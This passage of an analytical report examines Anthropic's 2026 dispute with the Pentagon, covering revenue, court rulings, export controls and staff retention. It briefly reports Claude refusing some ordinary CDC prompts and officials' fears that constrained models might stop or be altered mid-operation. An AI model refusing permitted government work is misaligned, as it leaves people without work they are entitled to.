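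Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, but the dispute is unlikely to be the main cause. A reaction to the February orders should have appeared in the second quarter, when Anthropic was growing fastest. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to problems with data retention in Fable and to a period of weaker model quality, when customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus and admired OpenAI's Astra. Some people also claimed that business use dips in the summer.

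OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms, had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, more than half of it from enterprise customers, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. If businesses provided 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, as they did in the first half of the year, Anthropic's revenue from them was about $13.4 billion. OpenAI's better relations with the Pentagon evidently didn't give it the lead in sales to private companies, though it might have sold even less to them without those relations.

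### What companies were paying for

Payment records give a more detailed picture of the months around the dispute. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, publishes an index of how many US businesses pay for AI, based on its customers' spending. The October figures below come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, the December and January figures from its *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), and the February and March figures from its *What drives AI adoption?* VentureBeat (2026) reported the April figures.

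| Share of businesses paying | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | about 35% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |

Anthropic had its largest monthly gain on record in March, when companies had most reason to worry about the designation. Fear of the government didn't stop the typical Ramp customer from buying Claude. Favorable publicity might have helped, since small-business owners also follow the news. But adoption was already accelerating in January, and February set a record too. If March had only matched February's gain of 4.9 percentage points, Anthropic's share would have been about 1.4 points lower. That difference is about 700 companies in a sample of 50,000, and some of them would have bought Claude for reasons other than the publicity.

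(Both VentureBeat and Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) give Anthropic's rise in April as 3.8%. It was 3.8 percentage points, or growth of about 12%.)

The index has a serious limitation for this question. It counts a business as a customer if it makes any payment during the month, as Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains, so a $20 subscription counts as much as a million-dollar contract. (Benaich is himself an AI investor.) The loss of an $80 million deal with two financial firms would have changed the index by at most two businesses, if those firms used Ramp at all. Large banks and defense contractors, the customers most likely to have been frightened, are presumably rare among the clients of an expense-management startup. Ramp has since begun to track spending per employee, which it announced in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*

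In January, about four in five of Anthropic's customers in the sample also paid for OpenAI, so the rise in Anthropic's share doesn't mean that companies abandoned OpenAI. Businesses that paid for both made up 16% of the sample, up from 8% a year earlier, according to Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist. Kharazian suggested that engineers might prefer one model and sales teams another. But OpenAI's share fell by 2.9 points in April, so some businesses had stopped paying it by then.

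Neither Ramp's index nor the revenue figures show how safety ranks among buyers' reasons for paying. Customers' complaints are more informative. Kharazian's list of threats to Anthropic's lead includes the outages and the cost of heavy use. Anthropic earns more when customers use more expensive models, even when a cheaper one would do. Uber's chief technology officer said that Uber had already spent its whole AI budget for 2026. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) also reported that companies were worried about price, and cited a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% said AI had cut costs by less than 10%. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that by October, total AI spending among Ramp's customers was growing by only 1.65% a month.

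Price and reliability therefore seem to matter a great deal to business buyers, and there is little sign that many chose or rejected Claude because of the two military limits. None of the reported examples from Smith's declaration involves a customer who disliked the limits themselves. A safety reputation could still help sales if, for example, a bank takes it as a sign that Claude will handle confidential data properly, but the bank might have trusted Claude just as much if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

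### What the prospectus tells investors

Anthropic discussed the dispute again in the prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it published on 26 October. According to Nolan, the company warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protections. Smith had described the same customer reactions in March.

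The prospectus, however, describes losses only as a possibility. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes it as saying that Anthropic "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of Trump's order and the designation. Companies get into legal trouble if they describe a serious loss that has already occurred as a risk. The wording therefore suggests that, eight months after the orders, Anthropic didn't consider its losses material. With $16.8 billion in quarterly revenue, it could still have lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

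A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence that the risk will materialize, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) noted that such warnings are routine and that SpaceX had included a similar one in its filing. SpaceX, however, was warning about losing the government as a customer. Anthropic gets less than 1% of its annual revenue from government contracts, so it has more to lose from private customers who are influenced by the government's attitude.

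The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June gave those customers another reason for caution. It affected even customers with no connection to the government, and Anthropic warned investors that it could happen again. A company that builds software on a model needs the model to stay available, so a supplier in repeated conflict with the government is a risk even if the supplier is in the right. One precaution is to keep a second supplier ready, and many businesses were already paying two.

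### The ban on Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic had given up business customers over a limit once before. In September 2025, it stopped selling to companies more than half owned by firms based in China or other countries where it doesn't offer Claude, wherever those companies operate. Unlike the two military limits, this rule applies regardless of how the buyer would use Claude. Amodei put the revenue lost by cutting off Chinese-linked firms at several hundred million dollars, but didn't specify the period.

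Relative to the company's size at the time, the ban was probably a bigger sacrifice than the Pentagon agreement. Judging by the growth rate that Kahn reports, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 was about $1.2 billion. If "several hundred million" is taken, for illustration, as $300 million a year, the ban cost about 13% of annual revenue at the first-half rate, compared with at most 0.7% for the Pentagon agreement. The true share was probably lower because revenue was growing quickly.

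Yet the lost revenue probably overstates the ban's net cost, because Anthropic also had commercial reasons for it. In its prospectus, the company describes attempts to copy its models through systematic queries. Zhou (2026) explains in *The China Clause* that such copying could let competitors sell similar products more cheaply. The ban makes copying harder, at least for Chinese-controlled firms that buy openly. Anthropic also warns that the US government might restrict sales to customers with links to China, so it might have lost some of the revenue anyway. An AI developer that cared only about profit might therefore have adopted the same ban, so it is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives than the lost revenue suggests.

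The ban also worried other customers much less than the refusal to the Pentagon, after which even a grocery chain thought it safer to cancel a meeting. A company generally knows who owns it, so it could tell at once whether the ban applied, and eligible companies had no reason to fear punishment for buying Claude.

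## Government contracts

Anthropic earns less than 1% of its revenue from government contracts, so losing the Pentagon's business could not hurt it much. But a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can also make other customers stop buying from that supplier, as the Trump administration tried to do in February and March 2026. Two courts have since disagreed about how much of that effort was lawful.

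### What the Pentagon asked Anthropic to give up

The military used Claude through other contractors' platforms, and those contractors agreed to a usage policy Anthropic had written for defense work. For a long time, nobody in government seems to have objected to it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that officials gave Claude the highest cloud security certification for unclassified work while the policy was in force. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, agreed to offer Claude to all three branches.

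In January 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to put language permitting any lawful use in every contract for AI services. The instruction appeared in a section of the order headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Taken literally, it meant that officials could no longer accept a supplier's restrictions to get a better model. Anthropic objected that the law would then be the only limit on use, and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind.

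Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 until 4 March 2026, five days after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. In a 15 January email, Amodei defended the limits Anthropic wanted to keep by pointing to how the models behave and where they fail. He said he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running its operations.

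Michael came away with a different impression. He later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. His memorandum recommending action against Anthropic described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Both accounts may be honest. Unlike a flat ban, a ban with exceptions requires someone at the supplier to respond to requests during an operation, so Anthropic's offer to be flexible made it look more like the holder of a veto.

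Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and nothing in the record shows that Anthropic tried to stop it.

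### Whether a supplier should have a say

The Pentagon's case is partly about reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Commanders plan around the tools they have, and a term like "mass surveillance" is imprecise. An officer who isn't sure whether a task counts as mass surveillance may avoid a lawful use, or may learn halfway through an operation that the supplier disagrees.

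In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody at the agency appears to have suspected malice. The military's version, Claude Gov, has no safeguard that can block a request, so this modest example supports the general worry about models obstructing government work better than it supports the worry about Claude Gov.

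The Pentagon also argues that elected officials, rather than suppliers, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can ban a kind of surveillance, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. If every supplier added its own rules, the military's powers would depend partly on which company had won the last contract.

Anthropic answered that a company may decline to sell its product for some uses, particularly where it knows the product is likely to fail. This argument works better for its limit on autonomous weapons than for its limit on surveillance. The maker of a model is well placed to judge whether it is reliable enough to choose targets, and Amodei said his objection to autonomous weapons might lapse as models improved. But Claude might be very good at surveillance. Anthropic was mainly judging what a government ought to do there, and the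 Pentagon's point about elected officials is much stronger. Amodei could reply that Congress had not yet considered what AI makes possible, so the public had never really chosen to allow such surveillance.

The Pentagon did not have to settle any of this to end the contract. Amodei had offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had plenty to choose from. A military that fears depending on one supplier can keep several. The arguments about vetoes are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but they don't explain why a company with no military work should stop buying Claude.

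### From Hegseth's post to the formal designation

Hegseth announced the designation on social media on Friday 27 February. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum justifying it on Monday 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

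On 6 March (5 March according to Lin's order), the department's chief information officer issued a memorandum ordering staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Counted from 6 March, the deadline was 2 September. The memorandum covered all the department's systems and networks and required officials to write the ban into current and future contracts with defense suppliers.

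Hegseth relied on two laws. The older one, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, arose from Congress's concern in 2010 that foreign suppliers could leave military networks open to attack. It allows the defense secretary to exclude a supplier if there is a risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The secretary must first decide that less intrusive measures would not work, and must tell Congress which ones he considered.

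The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines supply chain risk more broadly, because it covers what "any person" might do and includes the word "manipulate". Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority to review exclusions under this act, so Anthropic had to bring two cases on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington.

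The formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post, in which he barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Under section 3252, the department can keep a supplier out of contracts for national security systems, such as those for intelligence work or the command of forces. The rules exempt equipment that a contractor buys incidentally. An aircraft manufacturer could therefore have kept using Claude to draft job advertisements, but not as part of a targeting system. The law also gives the defense secretary no power over what other agencies buy.

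### Why the California judge found retaliation

Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and ruled against them permanently on 27 August. Trump's six-month deadline for heavy users of Claude to phase it out would have expired that day. The March injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from moving to other suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

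For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. Lin found direct evidence of this in the government's words. Hegseth had complained of Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The timing also counted against the government. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without anyone recording a supply chain concern, and the punishment came the day after Amodei published his refusal.

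The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin didn't accept this, partly because the government's lawyers had argued in another filing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. If so, Lin reasoned, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing on 27 February.

She also found the evidence of danger unconvincing. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. By the summer, the government no longer disputed that Anthropic can't access a model once the military has deployed it. Claude doesn't update itself, and the department tests each new version and decides when to install it. The government argued instead that Anthropic could "poison" a later version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model.

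The government also made procedural errors. Hegseth never told Congress which milder measures he had considered. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government labeled it a risk.

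Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and entered judgment for several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

### Why the appeals court in Washington disagreed

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while the case continued. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned at the 19 May hearing whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

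The D.C. Circuit's 25 September opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic, including one from former service secretaries and retired senior officers. It lists only one supporting the government, from Thayer. Judges Katsas and Rao nevertheless upheld the designation, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting.

Katsas's majority opinion depends heavily on the word "manipulate". As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains, the majority read it to cover anything a supplier does to shape how its product works, if it could deny the military some function. The majority assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

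The majority also responded to the point that Anthropic can't access a deployed model. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't be expected to keep an old version forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

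The majority accepted that Hegseth could break completely with Anthropic rather than use less intrusive measures, because those would have required examining every use of Claude by every major contractor. It treated the lack of advance notice as harmless. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June.

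Henderson read the definition differently. "Manipulate" appears in it alongside words like "sabotage", so she took it to mean something deceptive and deliberately subversive. In her view, Congress had not written the act to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the case, has her arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition, which is the opposite of her position.)

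Her reading seems more natural, though the majority's is not absurd. Nearly every software company sometimes removes functions from its products, so a definition that doesn't require bad intent could cover most of the industry. The majority's point about future versions has the same weakness, because nobody can test any model, including OpenAI's, in every situation it will meet. Anthropic differed in having announced in advance which uses it would not allow, which a supplier planning to sabotage the military would be unlikely to do.

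### How far the two rulings conflict

The rulings do not conflict on what the laws mean. Section 3252, unlike the 2018 act, requires an "adversary," and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about that narrower law.

The disagreement about free speech is harder to reconcile, since both courts considered the same events and memorandum. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but held that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

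There is good evidence that Anthropic was designated a supply-chain risk because it refused to sign, rather than because of Amodei's views on AI safety. Amodei had been writing about AI safety for years without being punished for it. When Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, he offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows that in their April order the judges, including Henderson, had already named the refusal as the impetus for the determination.

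However, the refusal explains only why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, not why Hegseth told the military's suppliers to end all business with Anthropic or why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to stop using Claude. Lin had to account for those measures, but the D.C. Circuit did not, because it was reviewing only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. It is quite possible that Hegseth dropped Claude because of the contract and that he and Trump went further because Anthropic had embarrassed them.

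On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company's main argument is that the majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions.

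Some outside commentary supports the petition. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements described different threats, though he concedes that such statements don't settle what a law means. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, complains that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

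The petition was still pending in late November. Morse expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction, and a rehearing would not guarantee a different result.

### Losing a contract and being punished beyond it

Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Anthropic had no right to a Pentagon contract and never claimed that it did. The table groups the measures by who had to stop using or buying Claude.

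| Measure | Who had to stop | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the Pentagon's own contracts | The Pentagon | Allowed, if the department follows ordinary procurement law |
| Trump's order | Every federal agency | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | Every company that does business with the military | Lin struck it down, after the government conceded that it had no basis in law |
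| Designation under section 3252 | Suppliers of national security systems | Lin set it aside |
| Designation under the 2018 act | The Pentagon, and contractors working on its systems | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Only the top row is an ordinary loss of business. The designation under the 2018 act is only partly one. A customer may reasonably keep a product it distrusts out of its own systems, including the parts that contractors build. But Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, pointed out after the May hearing that the department had ordinary ways to wind down the relationship and chose a rarely used security law instead. That law also comes with a public label, which frightened some of Anthropic's private customers.

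The wider measures put far more of Anthropic's revenue at risk than the loss of the Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year. In its evidence to Lin, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%. It estimated that its total 2026 revenue would fall by multiple billions of dollars, which is at least 20 times the agreement's yearly value.

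Those losses were forecast on the assumption that every measure would take effect, but Lin blocked most of the measures within a month. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic says the designation "has cost it billions of dollars in lost business". That is hard to reconcile with the company's prospectus, published a month later, which still described material losses as a possibility.

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic lost the contract. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic in March. The government argued before Lin that Anthropic had not suffered much harm, partly because its federal contracts had not been terminated yet. Lin attributed the lack of terminations to her injunction.

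### Which developers got the work

OpenAI gained most visibly, when it agreed on 27 February to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network. It accepted the lawful-purposes clause that Anthropic had refused, alongside its own safeguards. Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that leaked in early March.

Google later made its own agreement with the Pentagon, with restrictions that Google researcher Alex Turner believed had no legal force. DW reported that the Pentagon also signed up a group of AI suppliers that did not include Anthropic.

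By mid-July 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each received a separate award with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. Anthropic's departure therefore improved its rivals' chances of winning future orders, but it didn't free up a fixed sum for them to divide. The classified work may have been more valuable to them, because the military comes to depend on whichever models it has already approved.

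The new suppliers also took on a risk. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. A developer that signs an any-lawful-use clause and later objects to a particular use could face that designation.

The threat of designation also makes use limits riskier for every company that wants military work. A developer that keeps its limits anyway gives stronger evidence that it is committed to them, but if the risk grows too large, even a committed developer will give them up.

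### Agencies that came back for Mythos

Several civilian agencies quickly dropped Claude, though none of them had been arguing with Anthropic about weapons or surveillance. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Within days the Treasury had cut access, the Department of Homeland Security had ordered firewall blocks, and the agency that looks after nuclear weapons had told its teams to pause any work involving Claude.

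Parts of the government soon became interested in Anthropic again. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, a program to use its new model, Mythos, to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Anthropic had briefed senior officials beforehand and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration. News reports in the court record indicate that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

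The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, which had just told its staff to remove everything Anthropic made. Lin thought nobody who really feared sabotage would behave like this. The government could answer that it trusted Anthropic to look for software flaws but not to support troops in combat, where a refusal might lead to deaths. That position is coherent, but it is a reason to restrict particular uses of Claude, and the removal order covered every system the department had.

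The renewed interest is little evidence of the commercial value of a safety reputation. Officials presumably wanted Mythos because it was unusually good at cybersecurity, and there is no sign that they had become more favorable to Anthropic's two limits. The work may not have been lucrative either, since Anthropic provided substantial resources for it at no cost to national security customers. But the interest suggests that a developer with a good enough model can keep some government users despite a political fight.

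### The export controls of June 2026

In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The stated reason was a disputed jailbreak, and the action came from a different department than the designation and used a different legal power. It also affected Anthropic's customers in general, whereas the designation concerned what the Pentagon and its contractors could use. Many people still saw the withdrawal as a continuation of the same dispute.

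The evidence for a connection is circumstantial. In his February post, Trump had threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against Anthropic if it did not help during the phase-out. Offices within the Commerce Department had already acted on his order once, removing Claude from their systems in early March. On 3 June, Hegseth had refused to reconsider the designation.

By April, however, relations with the White House had improved and the government was exploring uses for Mythos. A jailbreak in a model with strong hacking abilities could also worry officials whatever they thought of its maker. Lin's August judgment lists many signs that the government wanted to punish Anthropic, but not the export controls. This omission is only weak evidence, because she was ruling on the government's actions in February and March.

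Without an internal document or witness linking the controls to the Pentagon dispute, it is safer to assume they were a separate security decision. Even if they were, the earlier dispute may have made officials less willing to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt.

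## Hiring and keeping staff

AI developers can't easily replace experienced researchers. Few people know how to train and improve the most capable models, and the leading developers all hire from the same small pool, as Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) explains. Anthropic's prospectus calls talent "one of our most important advantages" and describes a need to recruit people "who share our mission", according to *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

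Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue per employee at more than $6.6 million in the year to September 2026. At that average, about 15 employees bring in $100 million, as much as the Pentagon agreement could have paid in a year. Anthropic might lose more than that if 15 of the people who train Claude left and the next model came out late or was worse than a rival's. Losing 15 typical employees would cost it less, because the customers would stay.

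Rivals can match a salary more easily than they can copy a mission. OpenAI has paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. OODAloop reported that Amodei refused to match Meta's enormous offers in the summer of 2025 and said his employees were staying anyway. If he was right, some of them valued working at Anthropic enough to turn down more money. But employees can see whether a developer keeps its promises, and they may leave if it doesn't.

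### What employees signed in 2026

As Hegseth's deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They wanted both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). The organizers verified signatures but let people sign anonymously (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

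On Friday 27 February, Lee (2026) counted 176 signatures from Google and 47 from OpenAI on the joint letter. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* soon gave 573 and 93, and Hvylya, relaying The Atlantic, also reported nearly 100 from OpenAI. OpenAI's signatures roughly doubled around the time of the company's Pentagon deal, but Google's more than tripled, so OpenAI's increase may just mean that more people had heard of the letter. The total eventually approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

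The table compares the two most detailed counts, and a later letter at Google, with each company's workforce. Google's headcount comes from Lee and OpenAI's from *AI Talent Benefits & Compensation Guide 2026* (2026).

| Letter | Signatories | Workforce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We Will Not Be Divided", Google | 573 | about 187,000 | 0.3% |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", OpenAI | 93 | about 4,500 | 2.1% |
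| Letter to Google's chief executive, April | about 600 | about 187,000 | 0.3% |

Google's low signing rate is misleading because most of its employees don't work on AI. The first letter was also open to former employees, which could make its signing rates too high. Signing anonymously carries little risk, so it is poor evidence that someone would resign.

On 9 March, 37 Google and OpenAI employees filed a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuits, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. The best known was Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. The employees argued that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's competitiveness (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*). Someone could accept this argument without agreeing with either of Anthropic's limits.

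Google employees tried again in April, when about 600 of them urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject classified military work (Quartz, *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon*, 2026). The signatories included 20 directors and vice presidents, according to The Next Web. Google signed the deal anyway. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, said he was "incredibly ashamed" (IBTimes UK, *'Incredibly Ashamed'*), though his comment doesn't show that the deal led anyone to leave.

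Some of DeepMind's UK employees then sought union recognition. The Next Web reported that 98% of ballots were in favor, but DeepMind told AFP that there had been "no vote to unionise", according to Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*. Even if the 98% figure is right, it doesn't show how many people voted. On 20 May, DeepMind declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

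In July, more people signed a statement on an issue unrelated to the Pentagon, asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in AI development. Senior executives also signed, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and employees risk much less when their bosses sign too.

### Project Maven in 2018

In 2018, Google employees successfully opposed the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze aerial surveillance images. Thousands signed a petition against Google's involvement, and several resigned (Fortune, 2026). They wanted Google to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for warfare. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons, a pledge it has since removed.

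The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon still got its software. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the work.

The 2018 protest was larger than the one in April 2026. It drew "thousands" of signatures, so at least 2,000, which is more than three times as many as in 2026, even though Google had far fewer employees in 2018. Employees also told Fortune that they had lost much of their leverage since then. Another likely reason is that Google stood to lose more money by refusing. The US defense budget for 2026 included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

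### Who left, and the reasons they gave

Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation is the clearest case of someone leaving OpenAI over its Pentagon deal. She left in early March, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got". Early reports overstated her seniority. OpenAI said she handled hardware and operations within its robotics division, was not a researcher and did not lead robotics as a whole, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). If many of the people who build OpenAI's models also left over the deal, they did not say so publicly.

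People who changed employers later in the year mostly seem to have had other reasons. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), five current and former DeepMind employees attributed the lab's recent losses of staff to rivals' cash offers, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the attraction of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. They didn't mention military work, although Google had signed its classified deal only four months earlier.

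The best-known moves don't consistently favor one company either. In June, the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI within a day of Jumper's departure. By August, Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines, was reportedly returning to OpenAI. OpenAI could evidently still recruit top researchers after accepting the terms that Anthropic had refused.

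### Retention and hiring figures

The most quoted evidence that Anthropic keeps its staff comes from SignalFire (2025), a report in which a venture capital firm used public LinkedIn profiles to measure the share of employees who were still at a company two years after joining. The newest hiring figures come from an August 2026 analysis by the British firm Zeki Data, reported by Nolan. Zeki used public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, leaving out managers, executives and non-technical staff.

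| Developer | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | People hired for each one who left (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

All of Anthropic's figures predate the dispute. SignalFire's report appeared in May 2025, and SignalFire (2026) doesn't update the retention comparison. Zeki published its analysis six months after Amodei's refusal, but its ratios for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are for 2025. The table can therefore show that Anthropic was already good at keeping staff, but not whether refusing the Pentagon helped.

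The gap between Anthropic and DeepMind in the SignalFire data is small enough that chance could explain it. Anthropic had about 240 employees in early 2023. If the 80% describes a group of that size, its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 240), or about 2.6 percentage points, which is more than the difference between the two labs. OpenAI's 13-point deficit is harder to attribute to chance. But OpenAI's board fired and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, which could have unsettled staff regardless of their views on safety.

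SignalFire found that engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and put the ratio for DeepMind at nearly 11 to 1. Differences in the labs' sizes explain some of this. If a lab with 5,000 employees and a lab with 1,000 each lose 1% of their staff to the other, 50 people move to the smaller lab and 10 move to the larger one, a ratio of 5 to 1 even though employees at both labs are equally likely to switch.

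Zeki's ratios have a similar problem because a company that is growing quickly hires many people for each one it loses. Suppose that headcount grows by a fraction *g* in a year, and that departures equal a fraction *q* of the headcount at the start. The number of hires per departure is then

(*g* + *q*) ÷ *q* = 1 + *g*/*q*.

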